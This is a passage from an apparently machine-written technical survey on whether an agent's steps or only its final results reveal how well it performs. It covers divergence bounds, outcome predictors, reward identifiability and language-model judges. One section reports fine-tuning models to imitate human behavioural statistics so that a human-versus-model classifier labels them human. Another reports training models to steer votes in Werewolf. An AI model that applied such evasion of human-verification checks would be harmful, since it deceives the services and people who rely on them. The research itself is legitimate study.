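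This advantage is partly theoretical, because an evaluator usually has to estimate the policies from recordings. The 0.4 nats could also come entirely from choices that nobody cares about, such as the wording of a greeting. The inequality doesn't imply that every process signal is more informative than every outcome signal. Action counts, for example, also summarise the trajectory and may leave out the step that decided the game.

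Pinsker's inequality limits how much two agents' results can differ, given the KL divergence between their trajectory distributions. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so if the divergence is 0.4 nats, their win rates differ by at most 45 percentage points. The actual gap in the example is 5 points.

For long episodes, adding up KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter limit on the difference in expected returns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider a language model that writes 4,096 tokens, or pieces of words, where two versions of the policy differ by at most 0.0001 nats at each token. Applying the inequality to each token and then adding the results gives a distance of up to 29, which is useless when returns range from 0 to 1. Adding the divergences first gives at most 0.41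 nats, so the expected returns differ by at most 0.45. In their worked example, the total is only 0.01 nats, which lowers the limit to 0.07.

Li and colleagues study a different error, which arises because developers often estimate how well a new policy will do from text that an older policy wrote. The classical bound on this error grows with the square of the response length and comes to 1,677 in the same example, although the largest possible reward is 1. Their best bound is 8.2, or 4.1 if the developer also measures total variation distances directly. So the developer can know that the two policies score within 7 points of each other and still have no useful guarantee about the estimate. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives bounds for episodes of limited length, because the usual ones contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite without discounting.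 Its bound based on average divergence is tighter for long responses than its bound based on the largest divergence.

An average can hide a rare but large difference. If two policies differ by 1 nat in a state they reach once in a thousand episodes, and agree everywhere else, the whole-episode divergence is 0.001 nats. The difference can change a win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it matters a great deal if an agent in that state might delete a customer's records.

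### Predicting success from part of a run

The bounds don't show how well anyone can predict results from recordings. In *Divergent Paths*, a small neural network called Precog-RM predicts whether a language-model agent will complete its task. It turns the agent's actions and the environment's responses into a list of numbers and compares them with the averages for successful and failed runs of the same task. It therefore needs some runs of the task with known results.

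The test used three existing language models without further training. It included only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so Precog-RM couldn't score well just by recognizing easy tasks. This restriction also means the results don't apply to tasks an agent always solves or never solves.

The *AUC* is the probability that the predictor ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On complete runs, with about 33 labelled runs per task, Precog-RM's AUC was 0.93 to 0.95 on τ²-bench, 0.87 to 0.92 on a function-calling benchmark, and 0.78 to 0.87 on AgentClinic, where agents diagnose simulated patients.

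A complete run may contain obvious signs of its result, so predictions from partial runs are more informative. A version of Precog-RM trained to make such predictions could stop a run once its confidence in success or failure reached a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of τ²-bench runs early, predicted the outcome of those runs with 84% accuracy, and saved 20% of all steps. On the function-call benchmark, it stopped 37% of runs with 90% accuracy and saved 16% of steps. Lowering the threshold to 80% saved about twice as many steps, but accuracy fell to 74% on τ²-bench and 77% on function calls. The model was somewhat overconfident, since its accuracy was below the threshold in every case except function calls at 90%.

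On AgentClinic, early predictions were hardly better than chance. The models could often make a diagnosis from their own medical knowledge, regardless of the patient's answers or test results. When the researchers removed the ability to order tests, between 62% and 83% of the cases with mixed results showed no confirmed drop in success. They left those cases out of the evaluation, but AgentClinic still had the lowest scores. The recordings also lacked the final diagnosis. When a trajectory lacks its deciding action, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, and the trajectory can easily separate agents less well than the outcome does.

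The order of steps added little. Giving the network each step's position lowered its AUC from 0.91 to 0.81, and shuffling the steps when testing that version made almost no difference. A method that used order did best in only one case, for one model on the function-call benchmark. The actions alone predicted success about as well as the environment's replies alone. For the one model whose written reasoning was available, adding it to the actions and replies didn't help.

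Precog-RM also worked fairly well on models that were not in its training data. The average AUC was 0.80 after training on one other model and 0.84 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 when its training data included the same model. On new benchmarks, however, it did no better than an untrained network. This fits the lemma, because an action's advantage depends on the environment, so the same step can be essential in one task and pointless in another.

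Researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on τ²-bench retail tasks to test whether predictions could replace actual results. They stopped runs early and used the predicted result as the reward. Ordinary training raised the model's pass rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. Training with early stopping reached 31.9% with 47% less computation, and 28.3% with 63% less. The predictions preserved much of the information in the actual results, but the gains shrank as training relied on them more heavily.

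### Do better steps win more games?

Prediction shows that steps and results are correlated. A stronger test is to improve the steps and see whether the results improve too. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does this with games in which players have hidden roles, such as Werewolf, where the good side tries to identify the wolves and vote them out. The paper measures two skills: *social reading*, which is inferring the other players' roles, and *social influence*, which is getting other players to vote as intended.

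Language models were trained to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to direct votes elsewhere. The reward depended on the other players' votes. The table shows the reported improvements from the first 20 training steps to the last 20.

| Model | Votes for the Minion's chosen target | Votes kept off the werewolf | Werewolf team's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
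| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7% | +36.5% | +48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8% | +12.2% | +16.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8% | +3.4% | +5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2% | +3.4% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1% | +3.3% | +4.1% |

The models that improved most at steering votes also had the largest gains in win rate. But the final vote decides this game, so steering votes is almost the same as winning.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompts. They asked agents on the good side in Werewolf to track likely roles, plan how to influence other players, or do both, and measured the win rates.

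| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

For Qwen3-4B, planning influence without tracking roles cut the win rate from 21% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion does harm when the agent persuades others to vote for the wrong person. In the terms of the lemma, the advantage of a persuasive message depends on whom it leads others to vote for. Harmful persuasion would still raise a score based on how often others follow the agent. Some of the other differences are too small to rely on. Detecting a rise from 19% to 22% with 80% power would take about 2,800 games per condition.

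The researchers then trained agents in complete games. They rewarded reading and influence, and used the win rate only to check the results. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, while the reading score rose from about 0.05 to 0.70 and the influence score from 0.10 to more than 0.60. In nine-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%, although reading stopped improving steadily partway through. In Avalon, where players vote on teams for missions, the win rate rose from almost 0 to between 65% and 75%. This is good evidence that better steps can produce better outcomes. However, the reward wasn't independent of winning, because it favoured moving votes towards useful targets, and the good side wins Werewolf by voting out wolves.

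The trained nine-player policy also played 100 games against each of nine other models, which played the wolves. It won between 72% and 96% of the games, depending on the opponent. Across the nine opponents, the correlation with win rate was 0.91 for reading and 0.49 for influence. Without the strongest opponent, Kimi-K2.5, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.26. Accurate reading was thus the better indicator of success, but nine opponents are few, and some may have been easier both to read and to beat.

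Training on wins and losses alone was much less reliable. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 but ended at 0.38. Of four Avalon roles trained separately, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. If the evil team doesn't win through the missions, the Assassin can still win by correctly naming which player is Merlin. The trained Assassin said little during the game and concentrated on that final choice. A final result is much more informative about the steps when one step largely determines it.

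### Conditions for agreement

Similar steps guarantee similar results under these conditions:

- The agents face the same tasks, opponents and environment.
- The evaluator adds up the action distances over a whole episode, using states that one of the agents actually visits, and the total is small compared with 1. A small average per step is not enough in a long episode.
- If the total is large, the stakes are low enough to make up for it, for example because agents can undo their mistakes.

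Large differences in steps indicate a difference in results only under stronger conditions:

- The differences occur where the choice of action affects the result.
- Their advantages mostly point the same way, so that gains at some steps don't cancel losses at others.
- The process signal includes the deciding actions and whatever makes them good or bad, such as whether an agent is directing votes at a wolf or at an ally.

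## What an outcome reveals about the steps

Suppose an analyst has thousands of recorded episodes, each with a single final score, and wants to know which steps were good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an outcome reward does not show which step caused a success or failure. This is true of any single episode, but comparing episodes that share some steps and differ in others gives more information about which steps mattered.

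The question matters in practice because step labels are expensive. In the mathematics studies described earlier (Uesato and colleagues, 2022; Lightman and colleagues, 2023), people judged individual steps, and Lightman's team collected about 800,000 judgements. Much of that work would be unnecessary if final scores contained the same information.

### Recovering step values from totals

Suppose a game has three items, and each changes the player's score by a fixed, hidden amount. For each player, the analyst sees only which items they picked up and their final score.

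| Items picked up | Final score |
|---|---|
| Coin and ring | 5 |
| Coin and mushroom | 1 |
| Ring and mushroom | 2 |

No player picked up just one item, but the totals still determine all three values. The three totals count every item twice, so the items are worth (5 + 1 + 2)/2 = 4 together. The coin is therefore worth 4 − 2 = 2, the ring 4 − 1 = 3 and the mushroom 4 − 5 = −1. If the scores were noisy, the analyst could use linear regression on many episodes to find the values that best fit the totals.

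Now suppose that every player who takes a key also opens a chest, and that doing both adds 4 points. The key could be worth 4 and the chest 0, or the key 10 and the chest −6. More episodes of the same kind won't reveal the separate values. If the chest opens automatically when a player takes the key, the split hardly matters, because nobody can do one without the other. But if the recorded players chose to open it, the analyst can't predict the score of a new player who takes the key and leaves the chest closed.

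*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies what remains unknown about the rewards even if the analyst has the exact return of every possible trajectory. Suppose each state s has a number Φ(s), which is 0 for starting and terminal states. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves every return the same, because an episode gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Apart from the rewards for transitions that can never happen, this change, called *potential shaping*, is the only ambiguity left.

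On the small grid, the agent that goes north first receives −1, −1, −1 and +9. If Φ is 5 in the north-west corner and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, these rewards become −1, 4, −6 and 9. The total is still 6, but the second move now looks very good and the third very bad. Every other route to the goal also keeps its total.

Shaping also leaves the advantages unchanged. It subtracts 5 points from the value of every action in the corner, so the differences between those actions stay the same. The analyst may therefore be unable to divide a score among successive steps but still able to tell which choice was better in a given state.

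### When final scores are enough

Real recordings contain only some of the possible trajectories. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, gives conditions under which those are enough. The score must be the sum of the rewards for each step, each depending only on the current state and action. The analyst also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.

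The analyst chooses the candidate r̂ whose predicted totals have the smallest squared error on the recorded episodes. If every return is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √(C(π) · ln(N/δ) / n).

The terms are:

- J(π) is the policy's true expected return, and J_r̂(π) is its expected return according to the chosen candidate.
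- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- n is the number of recorded episodes.
- N is the number of candidate reward functions.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.
- C(π) measures coverage. For each state and action at each step, divide how often π reaches that pair by how often the recorded policy does. C(π) is the largest of these ratios.
- c is a constant that is the same for every problem.

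Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the episode length takes eight times as many for the same error. With 10 steps, 1,000 candidates, a coverage ratio of 5 and a 5% chance of failure, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take about 5 million episodes if c were 1. This is a worst-case bound, so a real problem may need far fewer. The bound matters because it grows polynomially with episode length rather than exponentially.

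That is surprising because the recordings may contain almost no trajectories like the new policy's. Suppose the recorded agent chose left or right at random at each of 20 steps, and the new agent always goes left. If the state is just the step number, the new agent goes left at each step only twice as often as the recorded agent did, so C is 2. But it produces the sequence of 20 left turns 2²⁰, or about a million, times as often.

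The proof has to rule out errors that cancel in the recordings but not for the new policy. Suppose a building has two entrances and two exits, all connected by one hall, and recorded agents use every combination. A candidate that overvalues one entrance by 5 points and undervalues one exit by 5 would give the right total for agents that use both, but the wrong total for agents that combine that entrance with the other exit. Since what happens after the hall doesn't depend on how the agent got there, a candidate can fit all the combinations only if its errors before the hall are nearly constant and its errors after the hall are too. Jia and colleagues apply this argument to every frequently visited state.

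The theorem limits the error in a policy's expected return, but not the error in the value of each step. A candidate that gives the key 10 points and the chest −6 predicts the right return for every agent that takes both. If the recordings never include taking the key and leaving, C is infinite for an agent that does this, so the theorem doesn't limit the error in that agent's expected return.

It is also less reassuring about language-model agents than it may seem. If the state is the whole text so far, the last state contains the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues note that the coverage ratio for states and actions then essentially becomes the ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially. A shorter description of the state could avoid this, but only if it keeps everything that affects later rewards and transitions.

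*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that collect new episodes as they learn. When some set of data could cover every policy under consideration reasonably well, learning from total rewards takes at most about H times as many episodes as a standard method that uses every step's reward. But the learner has to fit the rewards and the long-term values together. If it fits the rewards first and then uses them to explore, it can get stuck in a region where its episodes never correct the errors in the fitted rewards.

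Without good coverage, learning from totals can take far more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when each episode is very short. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems in which the reward depends on d features. With a reward for each step, an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a number of episodes that grows roughly as d², but the number grows exponentially in d if the agent sees only totals.

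### Scoring steps by what follows

A win flag is the simplest case of a sum of step rewards, since every step before the last can have a reward of 0. The analyst could recover these rewards perfectly and still not know which moves won the game, because that depends on how each move changed the chance of winning.

If the environment allows restarts, the analyst can return to an intermediate state, take an action and let a reference policy μ finish the episode. Averaging the results of many such runs gives estimates of Q-values and advantages under μ. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages can serve as step rewards for finding the best policy, while Q-values can fail in that role.

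In one example, an agent enters one of two rooms and then takes one of two actions. The rewards for the two actions are 1 and 0 in the left room, and 2/3 and 1/2 in the right room. The reference policy goes left and takes the worse action in either room, so it would receive 0 in the left room and 1/2 in the right room.

| Plan | Actual return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
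| Left room, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right room, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The summed Q-values are higher for the room on the right, but choosing it loses the agent a third of a point. The Q-value of entering a room already includes what the reference policy would earn there, so adding the Q-value of the next action counts later rewards twice. Advantages avoid this because, by the performance difference lemma, their expected sum is J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) is the same for every policy being compared, the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected return.

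A single advantage can still mislead. Entering the right room has an advantage of 1/2 and entering the left room has an advantage of 0, although the best plan goes left, because the reference policy plays so badly in the left room. An advantage therefore depends on how a particular policy would continue after the step, so an analyst who wants to explain an agent's own results should use that agent as the reference.

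Restarts also take many episodes. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing a 50% chance of success from a 55% chance takes about 1,560 continuations of each choice. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, tried to learn from far fewer by combining evidence about similar decisions. They took pairs of continuations that started from the same saved state but ended in different results, and found the first point at which the two differed. One such pair is weak evidence, because if both choices lead to success half the time, half of all pairs will have different results by chance. They therefore grouped similar decisions from many pairs and discarded groups of failed decisions that resembled successful ones.

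They used the remaining groups to train language-model agents, penalizing those decisions more heavily. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the 4-billion-parameter agent solved 57.7% of the normal tasks and 31.0% of the harder ones. When the extra penalties were instead applied to the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the same failed episodes, the agent solved 49.2% and 25.4%. This suggests that comparing results from a shared state located decisions worth changing, although each condition had only one training run.

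### How evidence fades with distance

An early mistake may be hard to detect in the final result because many steps follow it. Suppose an agent is either on track or off track, and at each step it has a 5% chance of switching from one to the other. It succeeds if it ends on track. With 10 steps left, an on-track agent succeeds 67% of the time and an off-track agent 33% of the time. About 28 episodes from each starting point would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. With 50 steps left, the success rates are 50.3% and 49.7%, and the same test would take about 148,000 episodes from each starting point.

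Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, turns this into a general bound. Suppose a step was either good or bad, and let Δ² measure how different the agent's state is immediately afterwards in the two cases. (The measure is the χ² divergence, which, like KL divergence, reflects how easily samples tell two distributions apart.) If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the divergence, then after k steps at most η^k · Δ² remains. Any test that uses only final results then needs at least

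n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k · Δ²)

episodes, where ε is the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss. The formula applies when η^k · Δ² is at most 1. In the example, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81.

For a fixed number of episodes, solving for k gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance at which such a test could work:

k ≤ ln(nΔ²/(1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η).

With a million episodes and Δ² = 0.1, Emadi puts the horizon at about 110 steps when η = 0.9, but only 32 when η = 0.7. Collecting more data extends the horizon slowly. When η is 0.9, doubling the number of episodes adds fewer than seven steps.

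This seems to conflict with the theorem that totals are enough, but the two results have different assumptions and answer different questions.

| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Sum of step rewards | Success or failure, depending on the final state |
| Question | What is a policy's expected return? | Was a particular step good or bad? |
| Evidence | States, actions and totals | Final results alone |
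| Coverage | Limited ratio between the new and recorded policies | Ratio can grow exponentially with episode length |
| Episodes needed | Polynomial in episode length | Exponential in the distance from the step to the result |

The choice of question explains much of the difference. In the example with 50 steps left, being off track lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point, so the mistake is hard to find in the results. An analyst who missed it would still predict the agent's win rate almost perfectly.

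An analyst who can see whether the agent is on track at each step needs only a modest number of episodes to estimate the 5% switching rate. They can then calculate the effect of an early mistake without having to detect it in the final results. This requires a good description of the state, but it shows that the exponential barrier to testing final results does not apply to every use of the recordings.

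Emadi also questions whether a sum is the right score when a single error ruins the result. If each of 100 steps is independently correct 99% of the time, an agent gets 99 steps right on average but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Among 50 language-model solutions to school mathematics problems, 16% had a step score of at least 0.80 but a wrong final answer.

One remedy is to add a process signal partway through. For a process with 50 stages, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 episodes, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so a final test can't cover the earliest stages. With one check at the midpoint, every stage is within 25 stages of the next measurement.

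### Step scores that preserve the best actions

An analyst who has assigned a score to each step may want to know whether maximizing those scores would also lead to the best final result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition. For each history h, let A_step(h) be the set of actions that allow the highest total step score from then on, assuming the best possible continuation. Let A_out(h) be the set that allows the best expected final result. Every policy that maximizes the step scores also maximizes the final result if and only if

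A_step(h) ⊆ A_out(h) for every history h.

Suppose a customer service agent has ten steps and gets a point for each successful database lookup. It scores highest by making ten lookups and no refund, so the condition fails. The condition also fails if refunding the right order and refunding the wrong one tie for the highest score, because a policy could then choose either. Wu and colleagues warn in particular about scores based only on the latest observation, which can leave out earlier evidence that changes an action's value.

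Potential shaping makes it impossible to recover individual rewards from totals, but it does not change which policy is best, so it is harmless to someone who only wants that policy.

However, the condition is too weak for ranking imperfect agents. Suppose three actions lead to success with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0, and their step scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. The condition holds because the best action has the highest score, but an agent that always takes the third action and fails would score higher than one that always takes the second and succeeds 90% of the time.

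### Learning to find errors from final results

The methods above treat steps as labels or numbers, but a language model can also read them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge recorded solutions and agent runs. Each judge wrote its reasoning, marked every step as valid or invalid, and then predicted whether the final result was correct. Its reward depended only on that prediction.

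The judges also got better at marking steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions with known results. The score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The improvements were smaller on agent tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge correctly located the first error, and the average accuracy before and after training.

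| Judge | HotPotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-bench | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +6.0 | 42.5% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | +0.8 | +7.6 | +6.4 | +6.8 | 43.7% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | −3.2 | +17.2 | +1.6 | +2.4 | 41.5% → 46.0% |

The judges' average gains range from 2.5 to 5.4 points. However, the last judge got worse on HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts, and most of its average gain came from the general assistant tasks in GAIA. Even after training, every judge located the first error less than half the time on average.

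Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a weaker link between steps and results. In mathematics, a wrong answer usually follows from a wrong step. An agent may instead fail because it never took a necessary action, collected too little evidence or explored unproductively. In such cases, there may be no clearly invalid step.

They support this with a lower bound on how much information the judge's written reasoning contains about the steps:

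information about steps ≥ H(D|R) − h(e) − H(D|Y, R).

H(D|R) is the judge's uncertainty about the result D before it writes any reasoning, when it has only its initial representation R of the task and the recorded run. The term h(e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate e. H(D|Y, R) is the uncertainty about the result that would remain if the judge also knew the correct labels Y for all the steps. Suppose the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and the judge's final error rate is 10%, so h(e) is 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine the result, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the labels leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the result, this minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

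This fits the results, but it doesn't show that a judge can locate errors. Where the steps determine the result, knowing only that some step is wrong counts as information about the steps. For example, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on mathematics in the study, its predictions of final results improved quickly, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. A version of the model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both.

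Most of the improvement depended on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give only its labels, its ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points when it also wrote out its reasoning. Two earlier methods that learned step scores from final results without written reasoning reached only 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 training examples. Training on final results probably rewarded the judges for using an ability to check steps that they already had, rather than teaching them what a valid step is.

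### Steps that never affect the score

If a property of a step never affects the score, we can't infer it from the score. In the earlier refund example, the final database is the same whether or not the agent asks the customer to confirm, as long as the customer would agree. A correct regression would give asking a value of 0, which accurately describes its effect on the score but doesn't show whether skipping the question broke a rule.

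A regression might still give asking a positive value if it leaves out the choice of order and agents that ask also tend to choose the right order. A language-model judge given the company's rules might flag the missing question, but it would be relying on the rules rather than the scores.

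## Telling agents apart when their results match

An agent's trajectory contains at least as much evidence about its policy as any result computed from the trajectory. How much more it contains in practice depends on the agents and on which parts of the trajectory the evaluator measures. Researchers have tested this on agents that score about the same as each other or about the same as people.

### Reward and similarity to human play

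In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) asked whether agents that earn more reward also play more like people. They recorded seven agents in three Atari games and five of the seven in Minecraft, for a total of 26 agent-game pairs. One agent learned only from the game's reward. Four learned to explore, and two of those also used the game's reward. Of the two that didn't learn, one acted at random and the other did nothing.

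To measure similarity, they reduced every screen to 8×8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then divided the number of distinct screens that both the agent and the human players saw by the number that either saw. If people saw four screens and an agent saw six, with two in common, the similarity would be 2/8 = 0.25. This is a process signal based on visited states. They didn't compare actions, because the agents' games sometimes repeated the previous action and the human players' games didn't.

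The correlation between reward and similarity to people was 0.67, so reward accounts for a little under half of the variation in similarity. With 26 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.8, even if the pairs are independent. The agent that did nothing came last on every measure, which raises the correlation.

The variety of screens an agent saw correlated more strongly with its similarity to human players (0.89) than reward did. Part of this correlation may be built in, since an agent that sees few screens can't share many with people. The recordings also cover each agent's whole training period, so they describe the agents' exploration more than their play after training.

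### People and language models with the same scores

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, looked at cases where scores match. In their *Process Turing Test*, a classifier tries to distinguish people from language models by how they work through a task. They used 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, and collected results from 97 people and from 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which they trained themselves. On each trial, a model received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as a click at given coordinates, which software carried out in the browser.

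In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks with different risks. The process features include how often the player returns to a deck after a win, how often they leave it after a loss, and how evenly they spread their choices. In a CAPTCHA task, people and models selected the right images equally well but clicked on them in different patterns.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, people's and models' scores didn't differ significantly. For every task, Rmus and colleagues trained one classifier on the process features and another on the score alone. The table shows the average AUC.

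| Information used | 13 tasks with matched scores | 17 tasks with different scores |
|---|---|---|
| Process features | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Score | 0.55 | 0.80 |

This is good evidence that people and these models worked differently even when they scored alike, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The researchers chose the 13 tasks because scores hardly separated the two groups, so a classifier that used only the score was bound to do badly on them. On the other 17 tasks, process features had an advantage of only 0.07.

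The score was also a single number, while some tasks had up to nine process features. If people and models differed by half a standard deviation on each of six independent features, one feature would give an AUC of about 0.64, and all six together would give about 0.81. Rmus and colleagues tested their classifiers on runs left out of training, so useless features wouldn't have raised the AUC. But several informative measurements will usually distinguish people from models better than one, whether they describe the process or the result.

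Some of the process features are results. In the Stroop task, where the player names the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour, they include accuracy on matching and on conflicting words. In a sequence prediction task, five of the six features are the accuracies at five levels of difficulty. An agent that gets every easy question right and half the hard ones has the same total as a person who gets three quarters of each. Scoring easy and hard questions separately would distinguish them without any information about their steps.

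A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were equal, either. With 97 people and 150 runs, a test has 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.36 standard deviations. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, so a task could be counted as matched when the score was still slightly informative. The median difference on the matched tasks was much smaller, at 0.08 standard deviations, so undetected differences probably matter less than the number of features.

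People and models didn't always get the same instructions. In the information sampling task, players turn over tiles before deciding which row has the higher values. People read that every tile they turned over lost them points. The printed prompt for the models doesn't mention this penalty, even though the number of tiles turned over is one of the process features. In the delay discounting task, people read that there were no right or wrong answers, while the models were instructed to reason about the trade-off. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the instructions. Three of the four authors also work for Proof of Human, a human-verification company with an interest in the result. An independent replication with identical instructions would be valuable.

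### Training a model to act like a person

If process features separate people from models, a developer can train a model to imitate those features. Rmus and colleagues tested this on three tasks that could be written as text: the Iowa Gambling Task, information sampling, and a card-sorting task whose hidden rule changes without warning. For each feature, they measured the distance between each model's average and the human average in standard deviations, then averaged the distances across features. The mean distance was 1.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.36 for GPT-5, 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.44 for Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices.

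They then fine-tuned five open models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Neither used reinforcement learning. One taught the model to predict each human choice. The other added a penalty for each process feature k,

((model's value of k − human average of k) / human standard deviation of k)².

Suppose people return to the previous deck 40% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that does so 30% of the time receives a penalty of 1 for that feature. Imitating choices reduced the average distance from people to 0.40, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.22.

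A new classifier was trained to distinguish people from models that lacked this fine-tuning. It labeled 44% of the Centaur runs as human, 7.6% of the GPT-5 runs and none of the Claude or Gemini runs. The next table shows the average for the fine-tuned models.

| What the classifier examined | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and features |
|---|---|---|
| Features included in the penalty | 42% | 66% |
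| Other features of the same task | 34% | 39% |
| A task not used in training | 17% | 20% |

The 70-billion-parameter model passed as human in 90.5% of runs on the features it had trained on, but in only 18% on a different task. The extra training mostly taught the models to match particular statistics. A fixed list of process features is therefore a poor long-term test of whether a user is human, because anyone who knows the list can train a model to match it. The classifier was also not trained on data from fine-tuned models, and one that was might detect more of them.

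### Agent Behavior Maps

To compare language models with each other rather than with people, Fujikawa and colleagues build the Agent Behavior Maps mentioned earlier from one shared set of recorded episodes. At each recorded step, they take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded action. They then *centre* these values by subtracting the model's own average, which removes its overall level of confidence. The distance between models A and B is

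D = √[(1/M) Σ (a − b)²],

where M is the number of recorded steps, and a and b are the two models' centred values at a step.

Suppose a recording contains three actions, and three models give them these log-probabilities:

| Recorded action | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Take the apple | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Open a drawer | −2.4 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
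| Average | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Model B is less confident than A by the same amount at every step, so their centred values are identical and the distance between them is 0. Model C has the same average as A but is more confident in different actions, and its distance from A is 1.06.

Fujikawa and colleagues had measured KL divergences directly for eight of the models. The map ranked the 28 pairs of these models in nearly the same order as the direct measurements, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so it is a good guide to which models are most alike. But the divergences estimated from the map were typically 7.5 times too large, and adding recordings didn't correct this, so the estimates don't reliably show how different two models are.

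In their main experiment, Fujikawa and colleagues placed 100 existing open models on a map, using 500 recorded episodes from ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks. All the models then carried out new tasks in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventures), BFCL (function calls) and MiniWoB++ (web pages). The researchers compared each model's actions with those of its five nearest neighbours on the map, and with those of the five models closest to it in measured success rate.

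They report an *effect size*. To compute it, they subtract the average behavioural distance to the five neighbours from the average distance to the remaining models, then divide the difference by the standard deviation over all pairs. A positive value means the neighbours act more alike than other pairs. In the table, the first number in each cell is for map neighbours and the second for success-rate neighbours.

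| Environment | Action frequencies | Edit distance | Adjacent action pairs | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52, 0.30 | 0.88, 0.65 | 0.96, 0.74 | 0.61, 0.41 |
| TextWorld | 0.33, 0.22 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.16 |
| BFCL | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.32, 0.21 |
| MiniWoB++ | 0.24, 0.13 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.28 |

In ALFWorld, map neighbours were significantly more alike on all four measures. In one task, the model Gemma 4 31B and its five nearest neighbours all succeeded, and four of the five took the same short route as Gemma. In the other environments, the two kinds of neighbour were about equally alike on most measures, and map neighbours were significantly more alike only in action frequencies in TextWorld and MiniWoB++ and in first actions in MiniWoB++. The recordings behind the map came from ALFWorld, which probably explains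 much of its advantage there.

The second number in each cell shows that models with similar success rates acted more alike than other pairs in every environment, so the outcome signal carried information about the process. Each success rate came from only 50 tasks, so its standard error can reach 7 percentage points, which makes the choice of neighbours noisy. However, the success rates came from the same test runs as the behaviour, while the map needed no test runs.

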